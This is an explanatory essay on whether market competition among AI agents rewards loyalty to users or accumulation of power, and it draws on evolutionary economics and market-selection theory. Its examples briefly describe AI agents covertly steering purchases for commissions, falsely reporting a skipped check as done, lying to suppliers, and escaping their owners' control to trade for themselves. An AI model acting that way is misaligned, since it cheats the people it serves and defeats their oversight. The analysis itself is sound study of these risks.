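# Does competition among AI agents reward loyalty to users or the pursuit of power?

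## What is being selected, and by whom

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation with little supervision, such as searching, writing, negotiating, buying and selling. Most current agents run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Many agents now work side by side and compete for customers, money and the computing power to run more copies. Through this competition, some behaviours become common and others die out, without anyone having to plan the outcome. Economists have argued about the same process among firms and traders since 1950. For AI agents, the practical question is whether competition favours those that serve the people they work for or those that gather resources for themselves.

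One online shopping agent might always look for its user's best deal. Another might take a commission from certain shops and steer purchases to them, so that its user pays £34 for a kettle on sale elsewhere for £29. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, list a systematic bias towards certain marketplaces among the ways AI shoppers could go wrong, and point out that it does more damage than ordinary mistakes. Random errors by many shoppers cancel out in a large market, but a shared bias does not, and it can distort prices for everyone.

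Whether the steering agent or the honest one is more common after a year depends on who gets the commission and who notices the price of the kettle. A steering agent that keeps the commission can spend it on running more copies of itself. If the developer gets the money instead, it can cut the subscription fee and win customers, including some who end up paying more overall. Users who compare receipts will switch to the honest agent, but the rest have no reason to. The company that trained the underlying model may also hear complaints and retrain it, which would end the steering everywhere at once. We therefore need to specify what is competing and who is choosing before we ask what competition rewards.

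### Selection without intention

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian gave the classic account of how a market can produce sensible-looking behaviour that nobody intended. He argued that a firm that cannot foresee results cannot maximise profit, as textbooks assume it does, because each course of action offers a range of possible profits and losses, the ranges overlap, and none is "the maximum". Alchian therefore looked at results instead of motives. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever they were trying to do.

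Alchian imagines travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which one can predict where the traffic will soon be, even if none of the travellers do. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic will shift there too, even though no driver changes route.

In this account, a firm survives if it makes positive profits, which only requires doing better than its actual rivals, even if they all perform poorly. Luck also plays a large part. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, with each pair stopping when its scores are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may owe its survival to skill or to luck, and one cannot tell which without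 knowing how many firms started. The same is true of an AI agent that has had a spectacular year, if thousands of others started alongside it.

In 1953, Milton Friedman drew the bolder conclusion that firms behave as if they had calculated how to get the highest expected returns. He compared them to the leaves on a tree, which lie as if each had worked out where it would get the most sunlight, though leaves don't calculate. A business whose habits lead it away from the highest expected returns loses resources and can keep going only with outside money.

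On Friedman's view, the survivors come close to the best possible conduct, while on Alchian's they only beat the alternatives that somebody tried. Alchian separated the chance that a type of behaviour appears from the chance that it survives once it has appeared. If every shopping agent on sale takes commissions, competition can select the cheapest or the cleverest of them, but it cannot select an honest one until somebody builds it. Both arguments describe selection for whatever keeps a business solvent, which may or may not include serving the customer well.

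### Variation, heredity and differential propagation

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents in traits that lead to success (heredity), and some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential propagation). Any population that meets all three will change, whatever it consists of.

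AI agents can differ in their weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, which largely determine what it can do and tends to do. Agents with identical weights can still differ in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or company puts before every conversation, and in their tools, such as a web browser or a payment account. The two shopping agents could differ only by one line about "preferred sellers" in a system prompt.

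Software can pass on its traits easily, since anyone with access can copy a prompt or a file of weights exactly. Selection can also work with inexact copies, because Lewontin's condition requires only a correlation between parent and offspring, which cultural transmission can provide as well as genes. Dan Hendrycks applied this to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), an early and much-discussed argument that such selection will turn out badly for people. He noted that even a developer who trains a new model from scratch reuses the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Companies also imitate each other's successful products. Alchian had already compared imitation among firms to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection, and had added that clumsy imitators sometimes innovate by accident.

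Differential propagation covers everything that makes one kind of agent more numerous than another, such as a company deploying a thousand more copies, a user canceling a subscription, or a developer withdrawing an old model. It does not require scarcity. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in a broth with food to spare, and the strain that divides faster increases its share. Similarly, the honest shopping agent could gain users every month and still become rare relative to agents that spread faster.

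*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimal experiment that meets the three conditions. Twenty agents answer arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. They run on the same model and differ only in their system prompts. Each starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500 units. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent pays one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. An agent whose balance drops below zero leaves the population. The experimenters then pick one of the five most profitable survivors at random, have a language model rewrite its prompt "with variation", and start a new agent with the rewritten prompt.

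The agents never learn the payment rule and get no feedback, so they can't tailor their behavior to the rule. The model's weights never change, so any change in the population must come through the prompts. A control condition removes two agents at random each round to show how far prompts drift when a language model keeps rewriting them without a market.

In this design, the market selects, while in the AI industry people make many of the decisions. Researchers disagree over whether AI evolves blindly, like wild animals, or under human direction, like bred dogs, but Lewontin's conditions can hold in either case.

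### Loyalty, power and conduct towards third parties

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Loyalty means acting for the principal's interests as the principal would judge them if fully informed, even when the principal cannot check. The law has a similar notion for human agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes the common-law duty of loyalty, under which an agent may not profit from transactions made for the principal, support the other side in a deal, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. A shopping agent that keeps commissions for itself breaks the rule against profiting from the principal's transactions.

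The words "if fully informed" are there because instructions always leave gaps. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify which customers the agent may target or how it may market to them. A loyal agent has to work out what the user would want, and an agent that exploits the gaps is disloyal even if it follows the instruction literally.

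An agent that fails its user may still be serving its developer well. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But private companies build the most advanced agents, and even an agent with no interests of its own could use a customer's confidential information to write personalised advertising or train the company's next model.

Power is control of resources that an agent can use to grow further, such as money, computing power, customers, and copies of itself. It doesn't depend on who benefits. An agent that manages a family's savings and reinvests every gain may end up controlling a great deal, and if the family wants this, the agent is both powerful and loyal. An agent can also be disloyal without gaining resources, for example by skipping a tedious check and reporting that it was done.

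An agent's loyalty to its principal is separate from how it treats other people. A purchasing agent might lie to a supplier about having a cheaper offer from a rival. Vending-Bench, a test in which a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business and negotiates with suppliers, allows such lies. The agent has behaved badly either way, but it was loyal if its owner would approve on learning of the lie and disloyal if the owner would be appalled. An agent can also be too kind to outsiders, for instance by telling a struggling seller the highest price its user is willing to pay.

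Because each of the three can occur without the others, evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. A market could be very bad for suppliers even if its agents never cheat their owners, and an agent's growing wealth does not by itself show who benefits from it.

### Selection by wealth and selection by choice

An agent can become more common by reinvesting resources it holds (selection by wealth) or because users, companies or developers decide to deploy and copy it (selection by choice).

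*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a nearly pure case of selection by wealth. The system, tested in simulation, is ordinary software with no language model. Each node is a rented server that shares media files and holds its own Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours it extends its lease, rents a server for a "child", or does nothing. A node with less than two days of lease left sends its money to the richest node it can find and expires. A child receives 40% of the Bitcoin its parent has left after paying the costs of the birth, along with a slightly altered copy of a single inherited number, "caution". This number sets how large a reserve a parent must keep after reproducing, from 81 days of running costs for the least cautious nodes to 114 for the most. No one reviews a node before it reproduces, so having enough money is the only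 requirement.

Language-model agents mostly live under a different arrangement. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, distinguish agents whose accounts and computing a human sponsor provides from agents that pay their own way. An agent crosses the line when its expected revenue over some period covers its running costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

Here $R$ is revenue and $C_{\text{op}}$ is the total cost of model use, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Below the line, the agent lasts as long as its sponsor is willing to pay. The sponsor's payments are Friedman's money from outside, and the sponsor chooses which agents survive. Above the line, the agent can keep running after the sponsor loses interest. Few agents seem to be near that point unaided. In *OpenLife* (2026), a long-running deployment of language-model agents with their own budgets,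 the first income an agent earned outside any assigned task was $5, from a stranger who bought its book of essays on day 85. Agents also have no settled legal way to own anything. Hadfield and Koh discuss legal personhood for AI agents as one possible route, which would require agents to hold assets in their own name that a court could seize.

The two channels can reward opposite conduct. Under selection by wealth, the steering shopper's commission is a direct advantage because it pays for more copies. Under selection by choice, the commission helps only if it buys something the choosers respond to, such as a lower fee, and it hurts if they discover where it came from. The outcome then depends on what the choosers can observe. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* lists both being useful to the user and merely appearing useful among the traits likely to spread.

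Real arrangements often mix the channels. A self-funding agent that sells services still needs customers to choose it, but one that earns its money by trading shares does not. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes a project called Spore.fun, in which an agent produces two offspring when its market valuation reaches a set threshold and "dies" when the valuation falls too low. Money is the criterion there, but the valuation depends on what investors believe about the agent, so an agent could in principle multiply by impressing speculators without being useful to anyone.

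### Deployments and models

So far "agent" has meant two things. A deployment is one running copy with its own prompt, tools and users. A model is the set of weights behind it, which may also be running in millions of other deployments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains a similar distinction in biology. Replicators are things that get copied, such as genes, and interactors are things that interact as wholes with their environment, such as organisms. For AI agents, weights and prompts are the replicators and the deployment is the interactor. A customer who cancels one shopping agent removes an interactor but leaves the weights unchanged. A developer who retires a model removes all of its deployments, including the honest ones.

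Selection at the two levels can favour opposite traits. Lewontin describes a mutant particle in the mould *Aspergillus* that multiplies faster inside the cell than its normal counterpart and crowds it out, yet a mould with only the mutant form dies. A prompt that steers purchases could spread in the same way among companies that run shopping agents, because each company earns commissions from it. Meanwhile, the developer of the model could lose customers as its reputation suffers, and train the next version to refuse such prompts. The reverse is also possible, since users of one deployment may value frank advice while the developer keeps whichever version of the model scores best on average approval.

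Control from above can persist even where the designers set out to remove it. Dogariu and Pouwelse wanted a network that needs no human operator once the first server is running. But every node checks a shared code repository once a minute and installs whatever it finds there, so a single change to the code changes every node, rich or poor.

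## When markets reward accurate beliefs

Friedman wrote about firms, but other economists soon applied his argument to traders in financial markets. In 1964, Paul Cootner reasoned that traders who forecast stock prices better than average would grow richer, so their forecasts would carry more weight and prices would move closer to true values. Under this argument, called the market selection hypothesis, markets shift wealth to traders with accurate beliefs and drive out the rest. Blume and Easley, who named the hypothesis, review attempts to prove it in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008). The proofs deal only with selection by wealth, since nobody in these models decides which traders stay in the market.

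### Betting on a biased coin

The simplest case has one bettor and fixed odds. A coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the bettor can stake any fraction $f$ of their wealth on heads at even odds, over and over. A win multiplies wealth by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$. Because wins and losses multiply, the long-run result depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier, which is the growth rate:

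$$g(f) = 0.6\,\log(1+f) + 0.4\,\log(1-f)$$

The growth rate is highest at $f = 0.2$, where it is about 0.020 per round. Betting to maximise this rate is called the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956.

A bettor who wanted the highest expected winnings would stake everything each time, since every pound staked returns £1.20 on average. But only about 1 in 165 such bettors would have any money left after ten rounds. Staking half is also ruinous, though more slowly. After 100 rounds, people who stake half have an average of nearly £14,000 for each pound they started with, but only because a few of them have made enormous fortunes. Someone with the typical 60 wins and 40 losses has 3p, while the Kelly bettor with the same record has £7.49.

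The Kelly bet can also be described as putting 60% of one's wealth on heads and 40% on tails. Heads then leaves 1.2 times the original wealth and tails leaves 0.8 times, as before. Described this way, the Kelly bettor divides their money in proportion to the true probabilities. This version of the rule also applies in markets, where the odds move.

### When the odds come from other traders

In a market, a trader's odds depend on what everyone else is willing to pay. Blume and Easley illustrate this with a market in two Arrow securities, one for heads and one for tails. Each pays one unit if its outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. The traders have logarithmic utility, which means that doubling their consumption always adds the same amount of satisfaction. Every period, each trader consumes a fixed share of their wealth and splits the rest between the two securities in proportion to the probabilities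 they assign to heads and tails. The price of the heads security then equals the average probability that traders assign to heads, weighted by wealth.

Suppose agent A correctly believes the probability of heads is 0.6, while agent B believes it is 0.5. They start with equal wealth, and the heads claim costs 0.55. If the coin lands heads, A's investment is multiplied by 0.6/0.55, or 1.09, and B's by 0.91. Whatever the price, heads multiplies the ratio of A's wealth to B's by 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.8. These are the Kelly bettor's multipliers, because B's belief is equivalent to even odds. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, A owns 88% of the wealth and the price of the heads claim has risen to 0.588.

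After the same tosses, a statistician who started out undecided between 0.6 and 0.5 would give 88% credence to 0.6. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, which is why Blume and Easley write that "the market is a Bayesian learner". But the market can't learn something that no trader believes. If the best-informed trader believes 0.55, the price settles at 0.55 and stays wrong. Alchian's distinction between a behaviour appearing and surviving also applies to beliefs.

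Blume and Easley proved a more general result in 1992, for traders who follow any rules for saving and investing. If one trader's rule gives the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, that trader eventually owns everything, and prices end up as they would be if that trader were the only one in the market. A trader's rule meets this condition if the trader saves at least as large a share of wealth as anyone else and invests in proportion to the true probabilities.

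However, accurate beliefs alone are not enough in this setting. Suppose trader C knows that the probability is 0.6 but splits their money evenly between the two claims to be safe. C then earns exactly what someone who believed 0.5 and bet accordingly would earn. Trader D wrongly believes the probability is 0.65 and splits their money 65/35, which is closer to the best split of 60/40. If both save the same share of their wealth, D drives C out of the market. This was the gap in the 1992 result. When nobody follows the Kelly rule, the most accurate traders may not be the ones who prosper.

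### Deriving the survival index

*Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) shows that among equally patient traders who choose how much to save, those who make accurate predictions prosper most and the others disappear. Traders are equally patient if they have the same discount factor, which is the weight a trader gives to consumption one period later. With a discount factor of 0.97, a unit of consumption next period is worth 0.97 of a unit now.

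In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) extended the analysis to traders who differ in patience. They studied Pareto-optimal allocations, meaning ways of dividing consumption in which no trader can be made better off without making another worse off. Competition leads to such an allocation when markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy and sell claims on every possible event at every date. Anything that holds for all Pareto-optimal allocations therefore also holds for the outcome of complete markets.

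"Better off" here means better off according to the trader's own beliefs, so an allocation can be optimal in this sense even if one trader is heading for ruin. As Blume and Easley (2007) explain in *Market Competition and Selection*, A and B disagree about which futures are possible. B is certain that, in the long run, half the tosses will be heads, so B will gladly trade any claim to consumption in futures where the share approaches 60% for consumption in futures where it approaches 50%. A is happy to take the other side. When the share does approach 60%, B has nothing left to consume because it has sold all its claims on that future.

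The formal argument compares the value of one more unit of consumption to each trader. Seen from the start, A's value for an extra unit at date $t$ is the product of three things: A's discount factor raised to the power $t$, the probability $p_A(h_t)$ that A gave to the history of tosses $h_t$, and A's marginal utility $u_A'(c_A)$, the satisfaction from one more unit on top of what A already consumes. In an optimal allocation, these values must balance between the traders once we weight them by constants $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ that reflect how rich each trader is to begin with:

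$$\lambda_A\,\beta_A^t\,p_A(h_t)\,u_A'(c_A) = \lambda_B\,\beta_B^t\,p_B(h_t)\,u_B'(c_B)$$

Rearranging gives the ratio of their marginal utilities:

$$\frac{u_B'(c_B)}{u_A'(c_A)} = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_B}\left(\frac{\beta_A}{\beta_B}\right)^t\frac{p_A(h_t)}{p_B(h_t)}$$

The next step is to take logarithms and divide by $t$. The starting constants fade away as $t$ grows. The share of each outcome approaches its true probability $\rho_s$, so what remains of the beliefs is the difference between the two traders' relative entropies. Relative entropy measures how far a trader's probabilities $\rho_{i,s}$ lie from the true ones:

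$$I_i = \sum_s \rho_s \log\frac{\rho_s}{\rho_{i,s}}$$

It is zero if the trader is exactly right and positive otherwise. Each trader's survival index combines patience and accuracy:

$$s_i = \log\beta_i - I_i$$

In the long run, the logarithm of the ratio of B's marginal utility to A's changes by $s_A - s_B$ per period on average. If A has the higher index, the ratio grows without limit. A's marginal utility can't approach zero, because A can't consume more than the economy's total output, which is bounded in the model. B's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which only happens if B's consumption shrinks towards zero.

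Risk aversion does not affect who survives because it changes only the shape of the utility functions on the left-hand side. The model assumes that marginal utility becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero, so no trader will risk being left with nothing, which excludes the gambler who stakes everything on each toss. Given this assumption, the shape of B's utility function affects how fast B's consumption falls but not whether it falls to zero. Even cautious C, whom D drove out when their savings rates were equal, survives in this model, because C chooses savings and investments together and, with A's beliefs and discount factor, has the same index as A.

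This result can fail without a ceiling on total resources. *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012) finds that in a growing economy, other things equal, the trader who is effectively less risk-averse survives. Blume and Easley showed in the same 2006 paper that the result can also fail when markets are incomplete.

### How much error patience can buy

An agent with wrong beliefs can have the highest index if it is patient enough. Suppose again that the true probability is 0.6. A believes 0.6 and has a discount factor of 0.97, while B believes 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.99. B's error lowers its index by 0.0201, the same number as the Kelly growth rate, but its greater patience raises its index relative to A's by $\log(0.99/0.97)$, or 0.0204. B therefore wins by less than 0.0003 per period, and the price of the heads claim settles at 0.5 even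 though A knew the true probability from the start.

If B's discount factor is 0.98 instead, the gain from patience falls to 0.0103 and A wins easily. The last column of the table shows how long the average movement in relative wealth takes to match one standard deviation of luck, with logarithmic utility.

| B's discount factor | Gain from patience | Cost of error | Survivor | Periods for the trend to match luck |
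|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0 | 0.0201 | A | about 100 |
| 0.98 | 0.0103 | 0.0201 | A | about 400 |
| 0.99 | 0.0204 | 0.0201 | B | about 530,000 |

Under the theorem, each row has a definite winner. In the last row, though, even if the coin were tossed every day, the lead would depend on luck for longer than most markets have existed.

Small errors also have very little effect. Relative entropy rises roughly with the square of the error, so an agent that believes 0.55 loses only about 0.005 per period, a quarter of what B loses. A discount factor of 0.975 instead of 0.97 is enough to make up for it. Large mistakes therefore lower the index severely, but slightly mistaken traders can survive if they are slightly more patient.

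Several traders can share the highest index. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that two such traders, equally patient and with beliefs equally far from the truth, can take turns owning nearly everything while prices swing between their beliefs forever. With more than three possible outcomes, a trader whose beliefs lie between those of the survivors can vanish despite having the same index.

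### Competition between learners

Unlike A and B, who never change their minds, real traders learn. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of possible models of the world, assigns each a probability, and updates those probabilities as results come in. Blume and Easley found that, other things equal, markets favour Bayesian learners whose set includes the true model. Which of those learners the market favours depends on how many parameters, or unknown quantities, each has to estimate.

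Suppose one learner assumes that every toss has the same chance of heads and estimates that chance. Another allows the chance to depend on the previous toss and estimates two numbers. If the tosses are in fact independent, both learn the truth, but the second learns more slowly. Each extra parameter adds about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log t$ to a learner's total forecasting loss by date $t$. The added loss per period shrinks to zero, so it doesn't affect the survival index, but the total never stops growing. With logarithmic utility, the wealth of the learner with one extra parameter falls relative to its rival's roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$, to around a hundredth after 10,000 tosses. But if each toss does depend on the previous one, the simpler learner never finds the truth. Its added loss per period doesn't shrink, and its relative wealth falls much faster.

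Theorem 8 of the 2006 paper was wrong about close races of this kind. It compared traders by summing, over all periods, how far each trader's forecast for the next period was from the truth. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gave a counterexample. *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari, 2017) showed how the theorem gives the wrong result for a trader who copies the leader, a strategy that some online brokers offer as a service.

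In this example, the coin is fair, but one trader believes that the probability of heads is 1/3 and another believes it is 2/3. A third trader, the copier, adopts the belief of whichever is richer, or believes 1/2 when the two are equally rich. The copier is ruined, although its forecast is never worse than the others' on any toss and is exactly right whenever they are tied. This contradicts Theorem 8, which implies that the copier takes over the market. The toss after a tie creates a new leader, who had put 2/3 on the outcome while the copier had put only 1/2, so the copier's wealth falls by a quarter relative to the leader's. The copier then matches the leader's bets until the next tie, after which it falls behind again. With a fair coin, ties keep recurring forever, so the losses compound even without trading fees. A company that rewrote its trading agent every quarter to imitate the most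 profitable rival could lose money in the same way.

The mistake doesn't affect the survival index for traders with fixed beliefs. Massari shows that the 2006 test can give the wrong result only when the gap between two traders' records grows less than proportionally with time, as it does between learners who are all approaching the truth. The corrected test compares a trader with the whole market rather than with one rival at a time. With equal discount factors, a trader vanishes exactly when its forecasts are less accurate than those of a Bayesian who initially gave some weight to every trader's beliefs. Risk attitudes still don't affect who survives.

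Many trading programs don't use a model of the world. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares Bayesian learners with no-regret learners, a family of algorithms common in computer science. Regret is the gap between an algorithm's growth and the growth of the best fixed investment rule, chosen with hindsight. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that its average regret per period shrinks to zero, whatever the market does.

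That guarantee is not enough for an agent to survive. Easley and colleagues prove that an agent survives if and only if its total regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. A Bayesian with a finite list of models that includes the true one has bounded expected regret. Such a Bayesian drives out even very good no-regret algorithms, whose regret grows only with the logarithm of time.

But the Bayesian loses its advantage if the true model is missing from its list. Its regret then grows in proportion to time, and it loses to any no-regret learner, however close the nearest model on the list is. The same happens if it makes small random errors in how it weighs new data against its existing beliefs. A Bayesian can also lose heavily when the world changes, because after years of evidence for one model it has almost ruled out the others and takes a long time to return to them. Easley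 and colleagues propose two remedies: never letting the weight on any model fall too close to zero, and running a no-regret algorithm in parallel, which takes over if the Bayesian falls too far behind.

Their main results assume that the true probabilities stay fixed and that traders ignore the effect of their own decisions on prices. Either assumption may fail for AI trading agents, especially if thousands of copies of one model trade together and account for their combined effect on prices. In a changing market, the agent best suited to current conditions may lose to one that adapts quickly.

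### What the index leaves out

For an AI agent, patience amounts to a rate of reinvestment. A trader with logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.97 consumes 3% of its wealth each period and reinvests 97%. An AI agent's "consumption" is any money that leaves the pool it uses to grow, including payouts to an owner. An agent that takes out 1% per period has B's advantage over one that takes out 3%, whether or not it values the future.

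The index is also relevant to copies. When traders have logarithmic utility and believe that tomorrow's chances depend only on today's state, Norman shows that their shares of consumption follow the replicator dynamics, a standard equation in evolutionary game theory in which a type spreads when it does better than the population average. In that case at least, the same mathematics describes wealth and a population of agents that multiply at different rates.

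The index does not depend on whom the wealth serves. Suppose two trading agents have the same forecasts and reinvestment rate, but one manages a family's savings as the family would want, while the other has escaped its owner's control and trades for its own account. They have the same index, so neither can drive out the other.

Extra income doesn't enter the index either. The constants $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ already reflect everything a trader owns and will ever earn outside the market, and their effect fades in the long run. If the steering shopping agent also traded, a fixed weekly commission would make it richer at the start but would not make its wealth grow faster. It would gain a lasting advantage only by reinvesting a larger share than its honest rival. A commission that rises with the number of copies works like a higher return on investment, which these models don't cover because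 they assume every trader faces the same prices.

Markets reward accuracy only about the events on which agents trade. An agent could predict share prices very well but badly misjudge how much risk its user can bear. It could also know how an investment is likely to turn out and tell its user something else, because the index depends on the beliefs an agent bets on, not the ones it reports.

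## When markets reward risk-taking and keep wrong beliefs alive

The survival index describes markets that never end. Suppose instead that 1,000 agents start with £1 each, play only five rounds of the 60% coin with separate tosses, and stake everything each round. About 78 of them win all five rounds and finish with £32 each, while the rest finish with nothing. A Kelly bettor, who stakes a fifth of its wealth each round, can finish with at most £2.49.

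Ranking the agents by final wealth will therefore put gamblers at the top, however many Kelly bettors took part. Nine gamblers are enough for a better than even chance that one of them comes first. If the organiser then replaces everyone with copies of the leaders, the new population will consist entirely of gamblers. About 92% of them will lose everything in the next five rounds, and the survivors will top the next ranking.

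A longer contest weeds out more gamblers. With 1,000 gamblers, the expected number still solvent falls below one after 14 rounds, and with a million it takes 28. Gamblers that stake only half their wealth each round are much harder to weed out. After 100 rounds, most of them have lost nearly everything, but the luckiest of 1,000 will have about 75 wins and £480,000. A Kelly bettor with the same record has about £3,300.

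### Overconfidence and growth

In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) argued that *noise traders*, people who trade on mistaken or irrelevant information, can also do well in the long run. In their model, these traders misjudge how much returns vary. They take too much risk and consume more, but they can earn higher expected returns than rational investors with similar risk aversion, and the probability that they eventually hold a high share of all wealth is close to one.

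This can happen because most investors are more cautious than the Kelly rule. Suppose shares return 6% a year more than cash on average, with a volatility of 20%. An investor who keeps a fraction $\pi$ of their wealth in shares then has a growth rate, over and above the return on cash, of

$$0.06\,\pi - 0.02\,\pi^2$$

Long-run growth relative to cash is highest at $\pi = 1.5$, which means borrowing to buy more shares. Relative risk aversion is a standard measure of caution, on which a trader with logarithmic utility scores 1. An investor who scores 3 and knows these figures puts only half their wealth in shares and gains 2.5% a year over cash. An equally cautious investor who thinks the variance of returns is half its true size puts everything in shares and gains 4%. After a century, the overconfident investor typically has about four and a half times as much. But someone just as cautious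 who thinks the variance is a sixth of its true size borrows enough to hold three times their wealth in shares, and their wealth grows no faster than cash.

High average returns don't prove that a trader will survive, as the all-or-nothing gamblers show. In a companion model from *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989), noise traders' unpredictable opinions make prices risky, which deters rational traders from betting against them, and the noise traders earn higher expected returns. But Blume and Easley point out that the supply of noise traders in that model is fixed, so it can't show whether they would die out.

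The 1991 model addresses survival but assumes that noise traders don't affect prices. *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (Borovička, 2013) reports that much of the support for noise traders' survival disappeared once economists let prices respond and let traders plan their saving. In Sandroni's and Blume and Easley's models of complete markets, an overconfident trader does not survive if a more accurate trader is equally patient, whatever their attitudes to risk.

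That reply depends on traders consuming some of their wealth along the way. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, studied two traders who consume only at the end. Markets are complete and prices respond to both traders, who start with equal wealth and have the same relative risk aversion $\gamma$. One knows how fast the economy grows on average. The other overestimates its growth rate by $\eta\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the volatility of output. From their solution, the logarithm of the optimist's final wealth relative to the accurate trader's rises with the length of the contest at an average rate of

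$$\frac{\sigma^2\eta}{\gamma}\left(\gamma - 1 - \frac{\eta}{2}\right)$$

This is positive if $\eta$ lies between 0 and $2(\gamma-1)$, and the accurate trader then vanishes. In one numerical example, growth averages 12% a year, volatility is 18% and risk aversion is 5. A trader who expects average growth of anywhere between 12% and about 38% would drive out one who knows the true rate. Pessimists always lose, and optimists also lose with logarithmic utility ($\gamma = 1$).

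The moderate optimist wins by changing prices. Optimism raises the price of claims that pay in good times and lowers the price of claims that pay in bad times. The accurate trader responds by buying more of the cheaper claims and giving up wealth in good times, many of which are quite likely. In the derivation of the survival index, the effect of the traders' starting weights faded over time. Here the ratio of those weights grows exponentially with the length of the contest, so it always matters.

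Borovička notes that if these traders also consume some of their wealth along the way and keep the same preferences, the more accurate one wins again. An AI trading agent that reinvests everything until someone checks its final balance is closer to the case where the optimist wins.

### Influence without wealth

In the previous section's betting market, a trader's influence on the price was proportional to its wealth. Kogan and colleagues show that a trader with almost no wealth can have a large effect on prices. In their simplest example, the economy pays out a random amount between 0 and 1 on a single date, and traders buy claims on that amount beforehand. If everyone has accurate beliefs and logarithmic utility, a claim on the whole amount costs half as much as a bond that pays 1 for certain.

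Now suppose another trader joins who wants 99% of the output if it falls below 0.01, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, and a constant 0.0099 otherwise. These payoffs together cost less than a hundredth of a bond, but the trader's demand for them lowers the price of the share to about a quarter of a bond. When output is that low, the other traders are left with almost nothing and would pay a great deal for a little more. The bond still pays in full then, so it becomes much more valuable relative to the share.

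The effect can last a long time. In a version with 400 periods, a pessimist starts with half the wealth and steadily loses it, typically holding about a thousandth of the total after 150 periods. Yet the market's reward for bearing risk, measured as extra return per unit of volatility, is still about three times what it would be with only the accurate trader. Holding too few shares for a long time is enough to have this effect, even without heavy borrowing.

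Conversely, irrational traders can survive without affecting prices, according to related work that Kogan and colleagues report. The share of wealth that a type of AI agent controls may therefore be a poor guide to how much it affects market prices.

### Errors that nobody can bet against

A mistaken trader loses wealth by making bad bets, but markets don't offer a bet on everything. Suppose next year will be sunny, dull or wet, each with a probability of one third, and traders can buy only a safe bond and a share that pays £2 in a sunny year, £1 in a dull year and nothing in a wet year. One trader, whose other income doesn't depend on the weather, thinks the probabilities are 45%, 10% and 45%. The share's expected payout is £1 under both sets of probabilities. If the share costs the same as a bond that pays £1, this trader buys none, just as they would if they knew the true probabilities,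 so the error costs them nothing. If somebody introduced a security that paid £1 only in dull years, the trader would sell it for 20p and lose money on average.

Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, prove this in general. Each security's price gives one equation that a trader's beliefs must satisfy. If there are fewer securities than possible outcomes, many sets of beliefs satisfy all the equations and lead to the same trades. A trader's survival therefore doesn't show that the trader's beliefs are right.

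Coury and Sciubba also show that a trader can survive even when their errors affect prices and they are less patient than an accurate rival. For example, suppose two traders with logarithmic utility both earn £11,000 in good years and £9,000 in bad years, which are equally likely, and can trade only a bond. The patient trader has a discount factor of 0.97 and knows the odds. The impatient trader has a discount factor of 0.96 and believes that bad years come 55% of the time. Impatience makes the second trader want to save less, pessimism makes them want to save more, and here the two effects cancel out. Neither trader wants to lend to the other at the going price, so both live on their own incomes forever.

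Under the survival index, the impatient trader would lose on both patience and accuracy. But without a market in claims on good and bad years, the trader's mistaken belief helps them survive by giving them an extra reason to save. If they learned the true odds, they would no longer have that reason. They would start borrowing and might eventually disappear.

Limits on borrowing can also protect mistaken traders. In *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Rieger (2018) simulated markets where traders could borrow only against collateral, and those without rational expectations survived.

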